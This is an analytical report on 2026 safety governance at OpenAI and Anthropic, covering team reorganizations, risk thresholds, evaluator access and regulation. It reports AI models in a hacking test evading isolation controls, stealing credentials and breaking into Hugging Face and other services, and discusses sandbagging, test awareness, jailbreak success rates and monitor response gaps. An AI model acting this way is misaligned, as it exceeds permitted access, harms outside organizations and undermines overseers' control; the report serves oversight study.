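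In 2023, the Preparedness team apparently reported to Sam Altman through one executive. After the merger, a specialist in charge of biological testing would report to Jain, who reports to Glaese, who presumably reports to Chen. That puts three executives between the specialist and Altman, and at least two of them are also responsible for making models more capable.

### The Hugging Face incident

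Eleven days after the news of the merger, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while it was testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to look for information that would help them complete a task. Fortune (2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

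OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger in its 2025 framework, but the requirements applied to releasing a model and to using it at large scale inside the company. Testing is arguably neither. In the same framework, OpenAI instructed staff to remove a model's refusals before testing it, so the most dangerous version of the model existed at the stage the rules covered least.

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its largest training runs and on models its own staff were using, which it considered the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI did not say outright that the Hugging Face test was one of the unmonitored runs, but it has since required monitoring for all such tests of its stronger models.

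The incident is poor evidence against the merger. OpenAI had set up its test environments and monitoring rules before the merger, and eleven days is too short for a new reporting line to have weakened them.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, apparently nobody lost their job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

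OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, the work continues under different leaders for different dangers. The accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team. In its statement, OpenAI did not mention an overall head of Preparedness or say what had happened to Scandinaro, whom it had hired for that job six months earlier. OpenAI's denial is fair if the three leaders work together under someone focused full-time on catastrophic risk. If they are connected mainly through Jain, who also handles the rest of OpenAI's safety work, the Financial Times was right in substance, even if the team keeps its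 name.

Streamlining before a share sale suggests that the change was not mainly a response to what had gone wrong in July, though it would not by itself show that OpenAI cared less about the work.

### One team or several

The case for putting risk specialists inside research is stronger than it was in 2023. The Preparedness team was originally supposed to measure a model and report to the people who would release it, which works reasonably well when the danger begins with release. But the Hugging Face incident happened during testing, and OpenAI's remedies involved changing how researchers ran their experiments. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life, beginning with sandboxes during research.

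Those protections use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much as the activity it monitors. A separate team could recommend this, but researchers would have every reason to object, whereas an executive in charge of both groups can order it. Specialists who sit with researchers are also more likely to hear early that a training run has produced something strange.

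The specialties also overlap less than the name "Preparedness" implies. A virologist can contribute little to a test of a model's ability to break out of a sandbox. OpenAI had been dividing the work by subject in its job postings for some time before it divided the leadership.

The main argument for one team is that dangers can combine. Constantin objected that under the new arrangement "no single team now holds the whole picture." Suppose one group finds that a model is fairly good at breaking into systems, another finds that it can work alone for days, and a third suspects that it sometimes does badly on tests deliberately. Each group might not be alarmed by its own finding. Someone who saw all three would worry that the model could escape, and that it could do so more easily than the test results indicated.

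OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its framework. If a model is High or Critical in any category and can also work for long periods without direction, the company has to assess the risk of the model acting against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI still has one body, the Safety Advisory Group, that is supposed to see all the evidence. But its members have other jobs, and they mostly read reports that other people choose to write. A full-time team can follow up a suspicion before anyone has written a report.

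The other argument is about independence. When the same executive is responsible for both fast progress and safety, that person can privately settle disagreements that used to involve two departments, without leaving a record. The merger moved this conflict of interest closer to the specialists, but OpenAI's chief executive has always had it, and the old Preparedness team could not block a release either.

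### Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the previous night. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

The evidence grew stronger over the next three weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts led separate assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system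 and combined them into complete attacks.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, the first time it had put any model at that level. The expert assessments were the important evidence because the Critical definition concerns well-protected real systems, and a benchmark of known flaws cannot show whether a model meets it. The definition refers to "many" systems, and one browser and one operating system are some way short of that, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious classification.

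In the first test of the framework's instruction to halt development, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, a narrower response than the instruction most obviously called for. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, four days before declaring Astra Critical.

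OpenAI could reply, consistent with the rule's wording, that the rule applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so by the time it made the designation. On that reading, a company can avoid a full halt by leaving a model at "cannot rule out" while it prepares the protections, then announcing the designation and the protections together. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress, and Astra's designation two weeks later used the 2025 definition.

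### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

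Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's test set to trick the model into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for Sol. At Astra's 8.5% failure rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters, stricter rules for accounts it considers risky, and investigators who look for misuse afterwards. The final risk therefore depends on how often all of these safeguards fail together, and OpenAI gave no figure for that in its announcement.

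OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, a model that attempts a break-in 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempts. Astra might also have recognized that it was being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say models increasingly do.

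OpenAI's third claim is that the safeguards on its public products in July would, it believes, have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the incident happened in a test that ran without all of those safeguards. Even if the safeguards worked where they were present, the company's problem was that they were missing elsewhere.

The new monitoring addresses this more directly. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour is a long time for an AI agent. In the 2025 espionage case, Claude sometimes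 found a flaw and used it to break in within an hour, and Astra is far more capable. OpenAI's monitors for the released model can stop it automatically, which seems the better design for any model this capable.

At the end of September, OpenAI went further and cancelled the launch of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). A cancelled launch is about the clearest sign an outsider can get that test results influence decisions.

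The merged organization paused training, restricted its best model and then withheld another. That is more than the separate team is publicly known to have achieved, which counts against the view that safety work loses influence when it moves into research. The comparison is not fair, though, because the separate team never had a Critical model to deal with, and the new organization acted just after an embarrassing public failure, when OpenAI would probably have been cautious under any arrangement. OpenAI's three announcements about Astra between August 7 and September 1 did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, so they do not show whose advice the company was following.

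### A resignation over the pace of work

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic at the start of October. Constantin quotes the essay as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that Robinson thinks no longer works as models become more capable. Robinson described his former colleagues as clever and hard-working, but said the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care.

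Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The comparison fits the July incident quite well, because a test with reduced safeguards needs other barriers that hold if the first one fails. OpenAI has since redesigned its networks so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet.

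OpenAI had made a similar comparison a few days earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those in other dangerous industries, but OpenAI doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in ways that are hard to predict at each new level of ability.

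The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do before anyone can meet the standard than about the standard itself. Robinson proposes slowing down. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. AI calls for more care than nuclear power because it is harder to predict, whereas a nuclear engineer knows roughly what a reactor will do before switching it on.

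Neither Robinson nor OpenAI used the comparison to argue for or against a single risk team. But a safety case for a training run would have to combine evidence on biology, hacking, autonomy and alignment, and someone would have to be responsible for the whole argument. If OpenAI starts writing safety cases, it will need to recreate much of the overall view that critics of the reorganization fear it has lost.

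### Three dismissals

The arguments over openness became more bitter that week. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported on October 1 that three employees had left after an internal investigation. Other reports date the dismissals to October 9, when the Associated Press covered the story and OpenAI publicly defended its decision. If the accounts concern the same three people, as the matching number and accusation suggest, the dismissals must have happened by October 1.

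OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". It told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say publicly what information it accused them of mishandling.

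The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. In the letter, the researchers said Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

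Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company that holds dangerous information about hacking and biology needs strict rules, and someone can break them with good intentions. But OpenAI's account is vague, which makes the researchers' version hard to rule out. An employee whose job is to inform an outside investigator will also often know things the company would rather keep private.

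Both sides could be partly right. Even if the three did break a rule, their colleagues might conclude that it is safer to tell an evaluator too little than too much. The letter warned that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. It also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors into the company. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of embedded assessors, who will depend on employees being willing to tell them where to look.

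This is a more serious problem for a divided organization than for a single team. When different people hold different parts of the evidence, the company relies on them to share their concerns, including with people outside their own reporting line. It is unclear from the public accounts whether any of the three had worked on Preparedness, so the case is better evidence about the conditions for such work at OpenAI than about the team itself.

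### A specialist on the board committee

Altman's decisions also came under a new overseer that autumn. On September 9, Paul Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

Christiano is more alarmed than most company directors say they are, estimating a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. A constant 4% annual risk would total only about 11.5% over three years, so the estimates imply that the risk will rise, averaging nearly 6% a year in the second and third years. Christiano presents them as rough beliefs, not the output of a model.

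The reasoning behind them concerns AI research that runs without people. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years, but that six months might then bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. Companies also train agents to get as much reward as they can, and agents trained this way could learn to evade human control and hide the evidence. Christiano considered recent incidents a sign that this worry is more than theoretical.

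Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining the board. Outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, the cancelled launch counts in OpenAI's favour but the unexplained dismissals do not.

Christiano's appointment partly addresses a concern from 2023, when it was unclear whether a newly overhauled board would be confident enough to overrule Altman on a technical question. At least one member of the committee can now read a test report critically and notice a missing experiment. Christiano joined six days after Astra's release, too late to influence it, and there is no public evidence that the committee had a role in cancelling Astra's successor.

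The committee can demand reports and reverse decisions, but the 2025 framework does not require OpenAI's leaders to consult it before releasing a model. So the committee has to learn of a problem in time to act, and most of its information will come from the executives it oversees.

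## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its reviewers

AI companies have to use their test results and threat intelligence to judge how dangerous their models are overall, and Anthropic publishes its attempts to do so. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15. These include Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to keep for its own use.

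### Four threats and how Anthropic rates them

Anthropic rated four threats: misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, help with known chemical and biological weapons, and help with new ones. It did not rate cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, Mowshowitz finds this omission odd but understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. The omission is odder because cybersecurity is the Frontier Red Team's main subject and the reason Anthropic restricted its Mythos models.

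The misalignment section, more than 60 pages long, shows the method most clearly. Anthropic divides the risk by kind of misalignment. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage, and a 10% chance that the tendency would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000. But if a tendency got through all of Anthropic's testing, the company's detectors are likely to miss it too. If the safeguards then stop only half the attempts, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Mowshowitz rejects one of Anthropic's claims for this reason, arguing that a company is unlikely to have mitigated a widespread problem that it failed to detect.

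Anthropic also relies on monitoring how models behave inside the company. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into real organizations during tests until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search.

The individual claims supported a rating of "very low", as in February, but Anthropic chose "low" because its reasoning might be wrong. It also had Claude review the assessment and included the review. Claude raised a concern that Mowshowitz also raised, that a company which knows how it will measure a model may end up training the model to do well on that measure.

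### The chemical and biological section

*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier Claude model, gives Anthropic's test for help with known weapons. A model meets the test if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. The model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and it combined knowledge from different fields well. This judgement was firmer than in 2025, when Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. By August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was acting as though its models had crossed the chemical and biological threshold.

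The evidence does not quite match the threat model, though. It shows models saving experts time, while the threat model is about models helping a novice through months of laboratory work, which did not happen in the Active Site trial. Treating the threshold as crossed is the cautious choice, and it makes the safeguards more important than the exact test scores.

Anthropic listed four groups of safeguards for Mythos Preview: real-time filters on conversations, controls on who may use the model without those filters, a bug bounty and threat intelligence to find ways around the filters, and security to prevent theft of the weights. It considered the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". In its February report, Anthropic had also examined whether attackers could obtain "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the filters on a wide range of questions, and whether the company could fix them.

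All of this assumes that the filters are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these protections, until April 2026. The unfiltered traffic came to 133 million chats, or roughly 400,000 a day. By the end of the period the February report covered, the gap had lasted about nine months, and Anthropic had not noticed it.

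ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document from a cybersecurity perspective, says that Anthropic retroactively gave known weapons a worse rating because of the gap, though no worse than "low". That seems about right if the contractors were people the company could trace, since very few of them can have wanted a biological weapon.

The gap casts more doubt on the method than on the rating. A team could spend months on virology and jailbreaks and still miss it, because the fault was in something everyone took for granted. To find it, someone had to list every way people reach a model and check each one, which takes persistence but no knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's cyber evaluations had failed in much the same way, when nobody checked every route to the internet.

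Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. This is a sensible main scenario, because few people could design a new biological weapon. But a hostile government may already employ such people and want a model that makes them much faster, and that model might not meet the narrower definition. Most of the scientists in Anthropic's threat-intelligence cases, whatever their intentions, already had the expertise.

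### Who approves the report

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in more detail. Mowshowitz no longer takes any company's thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not. Both reactions may be sensible in a particular case, but setting a threshold in advance is meant to let outsiders check later whether the company kept its word, which they cannot do if the threshold moves.

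Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 rewrite added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already cause. Outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".

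Anthropic therefore decides whether its own redactions are heavy enough to require a reviewer. In April 2026 it partly corrected this by letting the trust request a review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic brought in METR to review the August report, although according to Mowshowitz the trust had not requested a review.

### A disagreement about the number two

METR reviewed two of the four threats. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

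For automated research, METR's staff had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two"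 would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR is right about this. Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its estimate, but a reader could easily have assumed a figure like 1.3 or 1.5. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and it mattered only because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as its threshold.

METR published its own estimate on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by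 a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

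METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" can both be true. Suppose the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI's contribution, the rate would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic's August statement was about this comparison between the speed of research with AI and without it. But the threshold in its policy concerns the overall rate of progress, so METR's doubling is more relevant to it.

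Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a real concern, since an account of how one company doubled its pace would help others trying to do the same. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

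On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. The company thus accepted the practical conclusion within a week, without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

### Why an internal team might miss it

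METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the February report, had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. An engineer who has used Claude every day for a year has no recent experience of working without it, and could misjudge its effect in either direction.

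METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the research before fully automating it. A team focused on when a model can replace a researcher may pay too little attention to models making every researcher somewhat faster.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability had also saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to show further improvement. The remaining measures gave conflicting results, as one suggested steady progress and the other a jump. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

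The six months between risk reports make this harder, because a company moving at twice its old speed would make what used to be a year's progress in that time.

Anthropic did have staff monitoring AI R&D acceleration. METR (2026) reports that when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 that summer, it interviewed a member of the company's AI R&D Intel team and received scores on 212 benchmarks. The private risk report shows that its writers had seen the acceleration and thought it might exceed a factor of two. The public version left out most of that doubt, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

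### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave METR more access and independence during 2026. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its summer test of Mythos 5.1 and had a veto over the misalignment review. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require redactions but can no longer veto a report.

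Sam Altman had promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match this access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The best evidence is Transluce's statement, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

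| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six staff; the first in-depth assessment took 11 weeks | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| **Payment** | None for the first assessment; free use of AI models | None; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
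| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **What the public learns** | METR's conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Results for released models only, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction. A company's most capable model may never go on sale, as with Anthropic's Model 2, and its staff may use it for sensitive work. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there, so directors could learn of a problem without the public hearing about it.

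Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them, whether in training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

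In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than Altman's promise, and the pilot may well satisfy it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

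Limited access can still produce useful results. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March, in which one METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Short visits suit narrow technical questions, but METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the pace of research depended on interviews and on data that no outsider would have known to request.

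It is harder to judge whether METR is independent enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close ties to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

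METR's funding is less of a concern, because it takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August. It has also published a finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which suggests that friendships have not stopped it from criticizing the company. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss its reviewers, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and rules on discussions with employees, a sensitive subject after the dismissals in which one researcher blamed a dispute over communication with METR.

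Almost all of this outside attention goes to alignment and automated research. Transluce is examining tests for deception and manipulation, and Apollo is examining whether models subvert control. METR's two reviews did not cover the chemical and biological half of Anthropic's list, where the missing filters were. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but only SecureBio clearly specializes in weapons threats. Government testers cover biological and cyber dangers, but they publish little and do not work inside the companies day to day.

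### What the law requires

Until recently, companies could choose whether and how to write risk assessments. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow it. The framework must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law does not require a named officer to sign these documents.

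The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing the risks at board level, managing them at executive level, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. The company must also give the people in these roles enough resources and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers.

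OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company's practices fit the EU and California rules. It covers model reports, security, incident response and outside expertise, along with the four dangers that the EU code singles out: offensive cyber operations, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so European rules seem to have brought a version of it back. The new document's definition of a catastrophe closely follows California's and is much broader than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

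OpenAI's chief executive, Safety Advisory Group and board committee already filled most of the roles the EU code describes. Independent checking is the hardest role to find in the company's published structure. Embedded assessors who report to the committee could do some of it, but a six-week visit on terms set by OpenAI is a weak substitute for a permanent internal auditor.

Such an auditor might have caught Anthropic's missing filters, because auditors routinely compare written policy with actual practice. The law is less likely to help with a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic could point out that its best estimate was below two.

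## Former officials, advisers and military customers

Frontier AI companies have recruited generals, intelligence officials and weapons scientists from government. Most of them sit on boards, give advice, deal with officials or help the companies sell to their former employers, rather than assess models.

### Directors, trustees and advisers

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. The company had formed the committee two weeks earlier with Sam Altman as one of its four leaders, so at first he helped oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024).

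In announcing Nakasone's appointment, OpenAI (2024) stressed cybersecurity and the need to protect its supercomputers, model weights and customers' data. His career prepared him well for preventing theft, but less well for judging whether a model could help a novice make a virus. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). OpenAI could have expected such suspicion because it stores so many private conversations, but the appointment is not evidence that the NSA can read them.

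Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2025. He had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. According to Anthropic, trustees advise the company on risks and have no financial stake in it. In their positions, Nakasone and Fontaine can question risk assessments that other people write.

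In August 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with 11 members (Anthropic, 2025). They included two former heads of NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, a former NSA cybersecurity director, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defense secretary. Few groups outside government probably know more about nuclear weapons and state hackers, but Anthropic asked the council to find "high-impact applications" for government, deepen its partnerships and support industry standards. Of these tasks, only the work on standards comes close to risk assessment.

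As a trustee, Fontaine is supposed to put the public benefit ahead of commercial pressure, but Fontaine also sits on the council, which helps Anthropic find work with government. Fontaine gains no money from that work, but may find it harder to question a partnership after helping to arrange it.

Most national-security policy staff do not decide what a test result means, though some work closely with testing, judging by the title of OpenAI's National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead. Sales staff are even less involved in risk assessment and have an obvious reason to prefer fewer restrictions.

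### The chemical-weapons vacancy

The specialists who set weapons-related safeguards also take part in threat research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. One copy of the advert, Anthropic's *Policy Manager*, lists as qualifications a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, at least five to eight years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and knowledge of dirty bombs. The pay was $245,000 to $285,000. Another version, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, lists duties that include designing evaluations and writing threat models, so despite its title the job is largely that of a national-security threat researcher.

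Journalists found the advert alarming but understood its purpose. Sim's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns* linked the advert to fears about AI and weapons during the war between Iran and the US and Israel. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 "very scary job openings" at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms.

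The adverts are weak evidence about how dangerous Claude is, since a careful company would hire such people before it needed them. They are better evidence that Anthropic expected a lot of work. A more practical worry is that an attacker could steal and use a weapons specialist's threat models and test questions, so the company has to guard these along with its model.

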